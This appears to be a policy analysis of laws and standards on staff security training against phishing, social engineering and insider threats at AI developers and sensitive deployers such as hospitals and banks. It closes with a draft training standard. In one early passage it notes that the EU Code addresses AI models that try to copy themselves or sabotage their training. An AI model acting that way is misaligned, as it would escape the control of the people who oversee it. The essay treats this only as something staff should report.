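The appendix does call for one kind of staff training, on "recognising and reporting insider threats". It doesn't specify who should attend, how long the training should last, how often staff should repeat it or whether they should be tested. A developer could show everyone a 20-minute video about dishonest colleagues and reasonably claim to comply. A better course would also cover honest colleagues who have been deceived or threatened. The same part of the appendix deals with AI models that try to copy themselves or sabotage model training, so staff may need to know how to report a model as well as a person.

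The item on background checks is more precise. It covers employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights or to the systems that manage that access. This resembles the two-step search the security lead at Frances's company used to draw up the priority list. The item probably covers the two contractors who reset logins at night, though they never touch the weights.

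Samwald and colleagues also ask for "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check that the protections against insiders work. They don't explain what this involves, but it might be a questionnaire about honesty or a staged offer of money for a file. RAND, which suggests occasional integrity testing at SL4, says it is unclear how well such tests predict behaviour, though some forms have deterred misconduct. A staged bribe deceives staff more seriously than a fake parcel notice does, so it needs at least as much legal advice and care.

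A company shouldn't count simulated phishing as integrity testing, because falling for a fake login page doesn't indicate whether someone would sell the model weights.

The Code calls for "frequent red-teaming" of network and physical access, as appropriate to the risk. The exercise could include a call to the help desk, but a company could also limit it to software and door locks.

A developer may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, it could argue that security keys and a block on device codes reduce the risk of social engineering more than a filter does. Keeping the filter and adding the keys would be more sensible, because the filter is cheap and stops a lot of bulk phishing.

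The Code's passage on "healthy risk culture" comes closest to measuring what staff do. Its examples of good signs include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people use and managers act on. These examples concern dangers from the models, but a security lead could ask the same questions about phishing, because an employee who is afraid to report one kind of problem may well not report the other.

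### How Europe checks

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, checks compliance mostly through written reports. A signatory writes one before releasing a model. The report must name the kinds of attacker the company means to stop, describe every security measure, explain how the measures meet that aim and justify any substitute measures. The AI Office gets the full text, except for anything that national security law requires the company to remove. For its most capable models, the company normally updates the report at least every six months.

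The AI Office can therefore learn that a company trains its staff without learning whether the training works. A developer could truthfully report that all employees complete an annual course on insider threats even if its help desk resets logins for upset callers without checking who they are. If the company has commissioned an outside security review, the AI Office should normally receive that as well, and a good reviewer would have called the help desk to test whether it could be tricked.

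Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, and one as small as Frances's could in principle be fined the full €15 million.

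The European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the power to request information, and the AI Office used it quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says that developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their additional duties. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests and describes these as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions to developers of the most advanced models covered cybersecurity.

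Written requests are a weak way to find out how staff behave, because a company can answer a question about cybersecurity with a list of software. Interviews would work better, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. Asking a help-desk worker what they do when a caller claims to be the chief executive would tell an investigator more than a certificate of training attendance.

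### RAND's five levels

RAND based its benchmarks largely on interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at leading AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, so the table lists only the measures about people that each level adds.

| Level | Training and testing | Other rules about people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Basic security training for new employees | Multifactor login for sensitive access |
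| SL2 | Periodic compulsory training for everyone, including on social engineering; phishing drills; lessons on configuration errors for those who manage sensitive systems | Security keys for sensitive work; easy, blameless reporting of lost devices |
| SL3 | Training on how to notice an approach; preferably, tests of whether staff report one | Background checks for everyone; screening every six months for people with access to the weights; two people to approve changes to sensitive code |
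| SL4 | Occasional integrity testing | A stricter insider-threat programme, with some monitoring; instructions for reporting suspicions outside the company |
| SL5 | Nothing new | Nobody works alone with the system that holds the weights; bodyguards and counterintelligence help for senior officials and people with access to sensitive materials |

RAND lists both security keys and phishing drills at SL2, so a company that follows the list can't substitute training for a more secure login. RAND asks for the key at every sensitive action, or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. If Frances's employer had met SL2, the attacker who stole her session might have read her mail but would have needed her key to reach the model weights.

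RAND is less convincing when it describes the drills. It says the security team sends phishing messages "to identify and educate noncompliant employees", which implies that clicking is disobedience, when quite often it is bad luck.

The drills at SL3 have a better aim, which is to check whether employees report a simulated attack by the security team. This gives the company a number it can act on. RAND only calls such drills preferable, so a company that ran none could still say it followed the benchmark.

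### Learning to notice an approach

SL3 training covers how employees can recognize an approach. *RAND's* list doesn't include details of what to teach, but its account of espionage covers most of them. Approaches often begin at a conference, in a social setting or online, with an attractive business or academic proposal. The person making the approach can hide whom they work for and choose a story that suits the target's beliefs. For example, an employee who thinks the company is too secretive might meet someone who seems to care about transparency. One who thinks AI is advancing too fast might hear about a plan to slow it down.

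Loyal employees might refuse a bribe and resist a threat but still help someone they believe shares their values. They might also accept payment for trying out a "new product" without thinking of it as a bribe. Many people expect to recognise a spy by a bribe or threat, so they could miss these approaches.

Some recruiters start by asking an employee for a small improper favour, such as copying one harmless file. They then call the favour a serious offence and threaten to expose the employee unless the employee does more. The employee can still go to the security team, but whether they do depends on what they expect to happen to them if they report it.

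RAND's advice on how to treat employees' mistakes is inconsistent. At SL2 it recommends blameless reporting of lost devices, but at SL3 it suggests telling employees that the company will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files or systems, even through negligence. An employee being blackmailed for copying one file as a favour would then have as much reason to fear the employer as the blackmailer. A company can limit the warning to deliberate theft and promise in writing to help anyone who promptly reports a mistake.

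Training staff to report worrying colleagues carries a different risk, which is that they may report honest people. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of stealing data, people had noticed concerning behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. This suggests that colleagues often notice warning signs, but it doesn't show how many honest people behave the same way.

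Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is stealing data, and that 40% of thieves and 5% of honest employees worry their colleagues. Among 100,000 employees, that would be 40 thieves and about 5,000 honest people. If all of them were reported, fewer than one in 100 would be a thief. The 5% is only a guess, but even if it were 1%, only about one in 26 would be a thief. The security team should therefore treat most of these reports as a sign that a colleague may be ill, in debt or unhappy, and respond with a private conversation.

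### Where the lessons stop

At SL3, RAND recommends enforcing policies through software. Its example of a rule that people can't reliably follow is to type addresses correctly. People have sent millions of emails meant for the US military to Mali by ending the address in .ml instead of .mil.

Another of RAND's examples is disabling links in emails from outside the organisation. That would stop a lot of phishing, but it might not have protected Frances, who followed a link inside a PDF. The company would also have to isolate attachments.

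Above SL3, RAND's list adds monitoring, inspections and restrictions, but no new training for staff. At SL4, RAND calls for a programme for people with direct access to the weights, comparable to the US military's programme for judging the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons. At SL5, the company protects its people so that nobody can easily threaten or extort them. This is consistent with the arithmetic for small teams, which gain little when each member becomes slightly more alert.

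The experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should include, so basic training and drills have broad support among practitioners. This agreement is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, since people who run training programmes may support them out of habit. The experts were much more divided about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder the most capable states. They argued most over measures that would slow down work or damage a company's culture.

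A small developer would have to change its staffing drastically to reach the higher levels. SL3 calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger. At Frances's 60-person company, that would be 24 people, or 40% of the staff. SL4 calls for about 100 people, more than the company employs.

It can still adopt the training from SL3, but it shouldn't claim to have "SL3 training", because a level describes the whole system. RAND warns that extra effort against one type of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. For example, a company could train its staff well and still have an unprotected copy of the weights on a forgotten server.

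RAND says that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Nobody inspects companies against the benchmarks, but they have some indirect force in Europe because the Code names RAND's report as an example of the guidance that signatories should compare their security with.

### Turning SL5 into a standard

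A separate group has started writing a standard for SL5, which RAND did not do. The first revision, from May 2026, deals mainly with measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings, specialised hardware and new skills within the organisation. The aim is to keep SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The measures for staff focus on vetting, monitoring and two-person rules.

This emphasis is reasonable for the attackers that SL5 is meant to stop. Vetting, for example, can catch an impostor before they get access to anything worth stealing. Training gets little attention in this revision, but that is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. A company can write a course in a month, so there is little reason to include training in a document about what to start building now.

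Vetting and monitoring also have limits. A background check shows whether Frances was honest when she joined the company, but it won't stop her from trusting a forged email three years later. Monitoring may detect odd behavior on her account, but an attacker who reads her mail at normal hours could look a lot like her.

### State and federal rules in America

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American state law aimed at the most advanced AI developers. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Frances's employer would almost certainly be too small for these duties to apply.

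Each of these companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't specify any staff training on deception or phishing tests. It requires companies to tell employees about their rights as whistleblowers, but this protects people who report dangers and doesn't teach them to recognise an attacker.

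SB 53 could still make training compulsory indirectly. A company must follow its published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer's framework says that everyone with access to the weights rehearses second-channel checks twice a year, the developer must hold those rehearsals. The risk of penalties also gives developers a reason to leave such commitments out of their frameworks.

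The state would learn little about social engineering from the law's reporting rules. Companies have to report critical safety incidents, but unauthorised access to the weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If an attacker stole a developer's weights by deceiving its help desk over the phone and nobody was hurt, the developer would have no duty under that provision to report the theft.

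New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach. It requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks, including security, and to report incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it leaves staff training to the developer. The deadline, which is shorter than California's, might encourage companies to speed up internal reporting, because they can't report an incident to the state if the employee who knows about it is afraid to mention it.

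The federal executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for testing AI models. These tests measure what a model can do, and a developer could take part without testing its help desk against social engineering.

The White House Accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, may matter more for staff. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. "Internal controls" could easily include who may reset a login, who approves copying the weights and whether anyone tests these rules, but it could also mean only rules about models. Meta is taking part even though it has not signed the European Code.

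An outside auditor can check much more than a regulator who reads a report, but will usually check only what the standard covers. If the minimum standards require "security awareness training", auditors will probably count certificates, but they will have to watch someone at the help desk work if the standards require proof that it calls back before resetting a login.

### What developers publish

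Developers' own security documents mostly describe technical controls. Anthropic's account of the security standard it adopted in May 2025 mentions more than 100 controls, including two-person approval for access to model weights and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store them. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's security levels to guide how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI's accounts of the 2026 attacks through poisoned software libraries also focus on technical fixes.

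This emphasis is sensible because limits on outgoing data still work when an employee has been deceived. It also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the companies prepare their staff. A reader can learn that two people must approve access to Anthropic's weights, but not whether the second person phones the first before approving.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private, because it would help an attacker to know which questions the help desk asks and how often the security team runs exercises. But a company could publish how many of its help-desk workers practiced handling an attacker's call last year, or how long staff took to make the first report in its latest drill, without helping an attacker much.

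The companies and the benchmarks also differ on testing. Google wants employers to replace surprise phishing tests with announced drills. RAND's SL2 has the security team send phishing messages to try to trick staff, and an auditor who took that literally would not count Google's drills. But the drills do measure reporting, which RAND values more highly at SL3. RAND's SL4 calls for controls equivalent to the strictest level of FedRAMP, the US government scheme whose annual phishing tests Google objects to.

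A company in this position can run the announced drill for its own benefit and the surprise test for the auditor, as Google does. The next standard would be better if it accepted either, as long as the company records how quickly staff report.

### Instruments, demands and checks

| Instrument and whom it covers | What it asks about staff | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: developers of the most advanced models that choose to sign | Training on recognising and reporting insider threats; periodic integrity testing; background checks. Against social engineering, email filtering only | Reports to the AI Office, which can request information and interview staff; fines under the AI Act |
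| RAND, SL1 to SL3: nobody is bound | Training for new staff, then periodic training and phishing drills, then training on approaches and preferably tests of reporting | No official check; companies may compare themselves |
| RAND, SL4 and SL5: nobody is bound | Integrity testing, closer monitoring and personal protection, with no further lessons | No official check |
| SL5 standard, first revision: nobody is bound | Mainly vetting, monitoring and two-person rules | No official check |
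| California's SB 53: large developers | No set training on deception; a published account of how the company secures its weights | State attorney general, who can hold a company to what it published |
| New York's RAISE Act: large developers, from January 2027 | No set training on deception; a published account of how the company manages risk | State authorities |
| US executive order, June 2026: developers whose models undergo testing | A framework for testing models, not staff | Tests of the models |
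| White House Accord: six companies, voluntarily | Undecided; minimum internal controls due by 31 January 2027 | Outside auditors, whom the companies agreed to hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Developers' own documents: the company that writes them | Mostly technical controls, such as two-person approval | The company itself, unless a law or an auditor holds it to them |

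## What the law asks of hospitals, banks and other deployers

The rules for AI developers have little to do with staff training, but most sensitive deployers had a training duty long before they bought an AI system. This duty usually comes from their sector's rules and protects one kind of data, such as medical records or card numbers. It covers an AI system that handles that data, but may not help when an attacker can misuse the system without accessing the data.

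### Health records in America

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, applies to hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle patient records for them. Each must have "a security awareness and training program for all members of its workforce", including managers. The US health department (HHS), which enforces the rule, stresses the word "all" in its *July 2017 OCR Cyber Newsletter* (2017).

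D3Rx's *HIPAA Security Awareness and Training* lists four topics under this duty: security reminders, malicious software, login monitoring and passwords. Phishing is not among them. The topics are "addressable", so a hospital can leave one out if it documents why the topic would be unreasonable and does something equivalent where it can. The rule doesn't set a length or an interval for the training or require staff to pass a test.

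HHS mostly checks compliance by asking for documents after a breach or a complaint. In 2016 and 2017 it also audited 166 health organisations and 41 of their contractors on selected duties, including the duty to analyse risks to patient data. Only 14% of the organisations and 17% of the contractors were substantially fulfilling that duty. HHS adds that many wrongly assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole rule. A hospital that buys a training package could easily make the same mistake.

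In January 2025 HHS proposed a stricter rule. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), training would have to cover how to identify and report social engineering. Staff would take it every year, and new staff within 30 days of getting access. The proposal would also abolish the "addressable" category and require multifactor login on almost every system, including for any change to a user's access rights. It doesn't specify phishing-resistant login, so a relay attack like the one on Frances Tull would still work.

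Hospitals shouldn't wait for the proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule. The government has reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Higgins and Hafkey's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). The existing rule remains in effect, according to HHS's *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM*.

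### Banks, insurers and card payments

The New York Department of Financial Services (NY DFS) adopted its cybersecurity rule in 2017. Its *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024) describes the rule as the model for many later federal and state rules. Proteus-Cyber's *Section 500.14* reproduces the original wording, which called for "regular cybersecurity awareness training for all personnel". Since April 2024, firms have had to provide "periodic, but at a minimum annual, cybersecurity awareness training that includes social engineering".

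Each April, a firm's top executive and its security chief must sign a statement that the firm materially complied in the previous year, or an acknowledgment that it didn't. Examiners can ask for the records behind the statement. Signing gives both of them a personal reason to make sure the course took place, but not to check whether it worked.

The New York regulator's October 2024 guidance on how the rule applies to AI advises firms to teach staff about AI-generated voices and videos, and how to verify unusual requests such as urgent payments. It also says that staff who deploy AI systems should learn how to secure them. This training is closer to what the evidence supports than most awareness courses are, but the guidance added no new requirements, so a firm can still comply with a brief lesson on phishing.

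Any business that takes card payments must also follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025), a private standard that the card companies enforce by contract. Under Requirement 12.6.3.1, compulsory since 31 March 2025, training on threats to the systems that hold card data must include "phishing and related attacks" and social engineering.

The assessor checks this requirement by reading the training material. For the neighbouring requirements, Bright Defense's *PCI DSS Requirement 12.6 Evidence Gaps Grow* says that assessors also look at training records and that interviews with staff matter. A company could therefore meet this requirement with accurate training material even if no employee remembers it.

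The standard treats training and technical defences against phishing as separate duties, and a note on WithPCI, a site that reproduces its text, says that neither can replace the other. A shop that gives all its staff security keys must still train them. However, ordinary users who sign in only with a phishing-resistant method, such as a security key, don't need a second factor to reach the card systems.

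The rules leave some room for better training, because a company may meet a requirement's stated objective in its own way if it can satisfy an assessor that its method works. The objective here is that staff understand "their own human vulnerabilities", know how attackers will exploit them and can get help. Rehearsed phone calls would meet that objective at least as well as slides.

In the EU, the DORA regulation has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to make security awareness programmes and digital resilience training "compulsory modules in their staff training schemes". The modules must cover all employees and senior managers, at a level that suits their jobs. Where appropriate, firms must also include outside technology suppliers in the training, which could include the company that runs a bank's AI system. The training requirement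 doesn't specifically mention phishing.

The largest or most important firms face a harder check. At least every three years, testers must attack their live systems using real attackers' methods, which can include deceiving staff. The test might expose a weak help desk that a review of the course material would miss.

### Government agencies and defence contractors

American federal agencies choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue, SP 800-53. Its control AT-2 requires training for all users of a system, including senior executives and contractors, when they start and then at an interval the agency chooses. For systems where a breach would do serious harm, the training must also cover "recognizing and reporting potential and actual instances of social engineering and social mining". Social mining means gathering information about an organisation to prepare an attack. For example,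 a recruiter might ask Frances about her project.

NIST's AT-2 control has an optional addition for practical exercises, such as unannounced attempts to deceive staff. None of NIST's standard sets of controls includes it, so an agency can leave it out. NIST's guide for assessors suggests reading the training material and records, interviewing staff, and testing the systems that manage the training. An assessor could do all three without seeing how an employee handles a suspicious call.

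Defence contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information must follow a shorter NIST list, SP 800-171. The version used in the Pentagon's certification scheme, CMMC, requires contractors to make staff aware of "the security risks associated with their activities", train them for their security duties, and teach them to spot and report insider threats. These requirements don't mention social engineering, though NIST's 2024 revision does.

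What a contractor must teach depends on its CMMC level:

- Level 1, for the least sensitive information, has no training requirement.
- Level 2 uses the SP 800-171 list. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself or hires an outside assessor every three years, and a senior official confirms compliance each year.
- Level 3 adds yearly training on social engineering and advanced attackers, and practical exercises for all users. Government assessors check it.

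Level 3 is unusual in making exercises compulsory. It also requires feedback to participants' supervisors, which could discourage staff from reporting real mistakes. A contractor can avoid this by telling supervisors which procedures failed without naming the staff involved.

These rules apply to contractors' systems that process the government's information. If an AI system does so, the people who run it need the training. A valuable model that the contractor trained on public data could fall outside the rules altogether.

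### Essential services in Europe

The EU's NIS2 directive covers hospitals, power companies, cloud providers and many others. It applies to the computer systems they use to provide their services, so it can cover an AI system regardless of what data the system holds. Each member state implements the directive through its own law.

Under the NIS2 directive, company board members must take cybersecurity training, while countries need only "encourage" companies to regularly offer employees similar training. However, the list of compulsory security measures includes "basic cyber hygiene practices and cybersecurity training". The directive mentions phishing and social engineering only in its introduction, which helps to interpret the training duty but doesn't create one.

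Authorities can inspect the most important organisations without waiting for an incident, order audits and ask for evidence. The maximum fine for these organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A 2024 regulation also requires cloud providers and some other digital companies to test, where appropriate, whether their awareness programmes are effective. Separate proposals could change NIS2, but they had not completed the legislative process in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

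### Security training written for AI

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) starts by requiring organisations to include AI security in their security training. This training must be regularly updated and "tailored to the specific roles and responsibilities of staff members". The code also requires all staff to keep up with the latest AI-related threats, and developers to be trained in secure coding and design for AI.

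The Code is voluntary, so "must" here means only that an organisation can't claim to follow the Code without doing these things. The Code covers organisations that run AI systems as well as those that build them. A hospital that adapts a model it bought also counts as a developer, so it must also train its engineers.

The European standards body ETSI adopted the same training provisions almost word for word in its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard. A European standard doesn't bind anyone by itself, but a hospital can write it into a supplier contract. ETSI has also published a guide to assessing whether an organisation meets the standard.

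Neither document mentions phishing or social engineering. The threats they name are mostly technical, such as data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data) and indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model will read). An organisation could follow the training provisions closely without teaching staff about a caller who asks an administrator to change a model's settings. The requirement to tailor the training allows organisations to cover such calls, and ETSI also recommends encouraging employees to report security risks in AI systems.

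The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed the plan for a code and a standard, but their support is not evidence that the training works.

### AI literacy is a different subject

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. Its original wording, described in the European Commission's *AI Literacy*, required companies that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among the staff who operate them. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy* (2025) says national authorities would start enforcing the article on 3 August 2026.

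A week before that date, the EU weakened the duty. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, requires companies to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff", but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The EU said it made the change because a strict duty didn't suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones.

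Under the Act, AI literacy means being able to use AI in an informed way and understanding its benefits, risks and possible harms. A nurse with good AI literacy knows that a triage tool can underestimate how ill some patients are, and she knows when to overrule it. She may still give her password to someone who claims to be from the tool's supplier. A deployer can teach AI literacy and security in one session, but a certificate in AI literacy is not evidence of security training.

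### A hospital with an AI triage system

Suppose a hospital with 2,000 staff buys an AI system that reads patients' symptoms and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. Five administrators can change the system's settings. The table compares the legal duties the hospital would have in Ohio and in Belgium.

| Staff | Duties in Ohio | Duties in Belgium | Left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
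| 90 nurses and doctors who use the system | HIPAA training | NIS2 training; AI literacy | Whom to call if the system's advice suddenly looks wrong |
| 5 administrators of the system | HIPAA training | NIS2 training; AI literacy | Verifying a request to change settings or install an update |
| 12 help-desk workers | HIPAA training | NIS2 training | Rehearsing calls from people who want a login reset |
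| 30 cashiers | HIPAA training; PCI DSS training on phishing and social engineering | NIS2 training; the same PCI DSS training | Practice with callers, since course material is enough |
| 3 supplier's engineers with remote access | HIPAA training from their own employer, if it handles patient records | AI literacy from their own employer; possibly NIS2 training | A way for hospital staff to confirm who is calling |
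| Senior managers and board | HIPAA training for managers | NIS2 training, compulsory for the board | A promise that staff may refuse them until a check is complete |

New York's financial rule and DORA don't apply to the hospital because it is not a financial firm. It could adopt ETSI's standard in either place, but doesn't have to.

The Belgian hospital will later also have to assign trained and competent people to oversee its triage system, because the AI Act classes emergency triage as a high-risk use. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records a 16-month delay to the high-risk duties for uses of this kind, from August 2026 to December 2027. The training concerns the system's advice, so it won't prepare an administrator for a dishonest caller.

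The most serious gap is in the administrators' row. Someone posing as the supplier could phone an administrator and ask for a change that makes the system rate urgent cases as routine. No patient record would leave the hospital, so staff who had learned to protect records might not see the request as a security matter. Urgent patients could wait too long before anyone noticed the change.

The hospital can close much of this gap with little staff time. It can require two people to approve any change of settings, after one has called the supplier on the number in the contract. It can also rehearse such calls with the administrators and the help desk. Two half-hour sessions a year for 17 people would take 17 hours of staff time, compared with 2,000 hours for a one-hour annual course for everyone.

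### Whether these duties have reduced breaches

No published study seems to have measured whether any of these duties reduced breaches. HHS wrote in 2017 that an informed workforce could have prevented attacks such as WannaCry, which locked computers around the world that May. WannaCry is a poor example because it spread by itself through a flaw in Windows that organisations had not patched. Technical staff could have installed the patch, but teaching nurses to recognise phishing would not have stopped it from spreading.

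The best evidence on whether these requirements change behavior is indirect. At the hospital that Ho and colleagues studied, the requirement got staff to complete the annual course, but their behavior did not visibly improve afterwards. Compliance rules also make better evidence harder to collect. Because of them, Rozema and Davis could leave only a small group untrained for comparison.

Researchers could instead compare New York's financial firms with similar firms elsewhere, before and after the state required yearly training on social engineering. They would have to separate the training's effect from that of other changes in the same amendment, including wider multifactor login from November 2025. They would also need many firms to detect a small benefit. Suppose 5% of firms suffer a phishing breach each year and training prevents a tenth of these, roughly the relative fall in clicks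 at the hospital. By the formula for sizing a phishing test, detecting the difference would take about 28,000 firms in each group, but New York's regulator supervises about 3,000 financial institutions. If training halved breaches, about 900 firms in each group would be enough, so researchers could at least learn whether the benefit is large.

A large bank or hospital can run a smaller experiment without breaking its training rule. It can give everyone the compulsory course but choose at random who takes it in January or July, then compare how the two groups handle the same messages in spring. It could also randomly assign half of its help-desk workers to rehearse calls, then compare how often each half calls back before resetting a login.

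## Writing a training standard and checking that it is met

An employer can satisfy most of these rules by holding a course and keeping attendance records. A rule could instead require staff to reach a set level in tests, or require the employer to show that it can withstand a realistic attempt to deceive its staff. The choice matters because employers tend to spend money on what auditors check.

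### Courses, click rates and demonstrations

An activity requirement is met when everyone completes a course or the employer runs a set number of tests. For example, the US health department recommends that medium and large health organisations hold annual training and send simulated phishing every month, as Ho and colleagues note. An auditor sees slides, names, dates and perhaps quiz scores. Employees can leave the video playing in another window and share the quiz answers, but a course can be useless even if nobody cheats. Everyone at the hospital took the annual course, and it had no visible effect on how often they clicked on phishing links.

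Activity requirements suit regulators who supervise thousands of firms, because records are easy to check. They also suit compliance managers, who know in advance whether they will pass, and companies that sell courses. Ho and colleagues write that employers buy training partly to satisfy regulators and insurers.

A result requirement sets a limit on the click rate, such as 5%, and the auditor sees a chart of past tests. An employer can stay under the limit by sending lures that are easy to spot, and at a small company the result of even an honest test depends partly on chance. With 60 employees, a rate below 5% means at most two clicks. If each person independently had a 3% chance of clicking, the company would still fail about 27% of its tests. If each had an 8% chance, it would pass about 13% of them, and running four tests and showing the auditor only the best one would raise its chance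 of passing to about 43%.

A single number appeals to boards and to training companies that can advertise a fall in it. It at least measures staff behavior. It could be informative in a very large company if an outsider chose the lures and the employer kept an untrained group for comparison.

Under a capability requirement, the organisation shows that it can resist and recover from a realistic attempt. The auditor might give a tester the correct password for a test account and see whether the tester can get in. The tester might then phone the help desk posing as a stranded executive, while the auditor times how quickly the security team cancels a stolen session. The organisation can game the test by warning the help desk which week to expect the call, putting its best worker on duty or leaving out the contractors who cover the night shift. The auditor should therefore choose the date and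 shift. Even then, a pass shows only that the organisation withstood the attacks the tester tried.

Google leans towards this approach, since it wants auditors to look at how fast staff report a drill. EU financial rules already require it of the most important firms. This approach costs more than reading attendance records and needs skilled testers, so a regulator with few staff has reason to prefer a simpler one.

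### A model standard for a 60-person developer

The standard below is an original draft for a company like Frances Tull's, and no regulator, insurer or industry body has adopted it. It sets no click rate, and it relies on demonstrations where one mistake could expose the model weights and on teaching where people only need to know something.

Tier 1 covers all 60 employees and the five contractors. Tier 2 adds duties for the 20 priority people, including the two contractors who run the help desk at night.

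| Clause | Basis | Compliance check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Login: everyone uses a security key or passkey, and no account accepts anything weaker. Tier 2 passkeys stay on one device. | Evidence from a real attack: intruders with correct passwords could not get into Cloudflare | Read the login system's list of permitted methods, then try a password and a texted code on a test account |
| 2. Resets and approvals: the help desk calls back on the number on file before any reset. A second person approves resets for Tier 2, copies of the weights and code releases. | Judgement | Phone the help desk on a shift the auditor chooses, and read the approval records for a month the auditor chooses |
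| 3. Reporting: in at least three of four quarterly tests, someone reports the message within 30 minutes. The security team removes it within another 30. | Partly tested: staff elsewhere reported this fast, but the target is a judgement | Choose the day and lure for one test, and read the recorded times for all four |
| 4. Teaching: everyone learns how to report before getting access, then spends about an hour a year on practice. | Partly tested | Ask ten people, picked at random, to report a message and say whom they would call after a mistake |
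| 5. Exercises: each Tier 2 team has one a year, with consent, and the company fixes what it exposes within 90 days. | Judgement | Read the list of faults and repeat the steps that failed |
| 6. Contractors: they follow the same clauses as employees with the same access, in paid time. | Judgement, prompted by the contractors who misused Anthropic's models | Compare the list of working accounts with the training list |
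| 7. Honest reports: nobody loses pay, promotion or a job for being deceived or for promptly reporting their own mistake. Deliberate misuse is not covered. | Partly tested: staff in one experiment found punishment unfair and stressful, but its effect on reporting is untested | Compare disciplinary records with the names of people who reported mistakes, and survey staff anonymously |
| 8. Outside contacts: security rules never block a disclosure that the law protects. | Law for some staff in California, otherwise judgement | Read contracts and course material, and survey staff anonymously |
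| 9. Exceptions: the chief executive signs each one, and it ends after 30 days. | Judgement | Pick an expired exception and check that the old rule applies again |

A company fails immediately if a weaker login works or the help desk resets a login without calling back, because either fault could let an attacker straight in. It has 90 days to correct any other fault.

The 30-minute target is demanding but realistic. Suppose Frances's colleagues report 5.62% of messages, as staff did at the American university, and half of their reports arrive within 21 minutes, as at the financial technology firm. If they act independently, a message to all 60 would draw a report within 21 minutes about 82% of the time. The company would then meet the target for reports in roughly 85% of years. The auditor should ignore tests sent only to Tier 2, because 20 people are too few to measure speed fairly.

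An employee who would lose access by refusing has not really given consent under clause 5, so people who refuse should keep their access and still follow clause 2. The auditor can record how many people took part without naming them. If most of a team refuses, the company should find out why before it plans another exercise.

The draft does not require a course for people who repeatedly click on simulated phishing messages. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Gordon and others of employees who had failed at least five simulated phishing messages in two years. After intensive training, these employees still failed more often than their colleagues in the next five tests. This doesn't prove that the training was useless, because they might have done worse without it, but it gives little support for making such a course compulsory.

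### Objections to making it compulsory

Critics argue that mandates produce paperwork rather than security, and the poor results of the US government's audits of health organisations support them. The criticism is largely right about activity requirements, so most of the checks in the draft are practical tests, such as surprise calls. These checks could also become a formality, because an auditor paid by the company wants its contract renewed, and staff will expect the call if it comes every March. Changing auditors every three years and sending their findings directly to the board would help.

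Others would drop the training, since it barely changes the click rate. The draft is close to this position. It puts secure logins first and limits ordinary training to about an hour a year. It keeps some training for attacks that security keys don't stop, and the field experiments didn't test rehearsals for those attacks. A sceptic could fairly reply that the lack of a test doesn't justify making rehearsals compulsory. A regulator could therefore enforce clauses 1 to 3 and leave these exercises voluntary until someone shows that they work.

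Small companies may say they can't afford it. At $100 for an hour of staff time, the costs for Frances's company come to roughly:

- $4,500 a year for security keys, spreading the set-up over five years
- $7,000 for everyone's hour or so of teaching
- $6,500 for the extra preparation of the 20 priority people in the first year
- $10,000 for five days of an outside tester and auditor at $2,000 a day
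- $10,000 for 100 hours of the security lead's time

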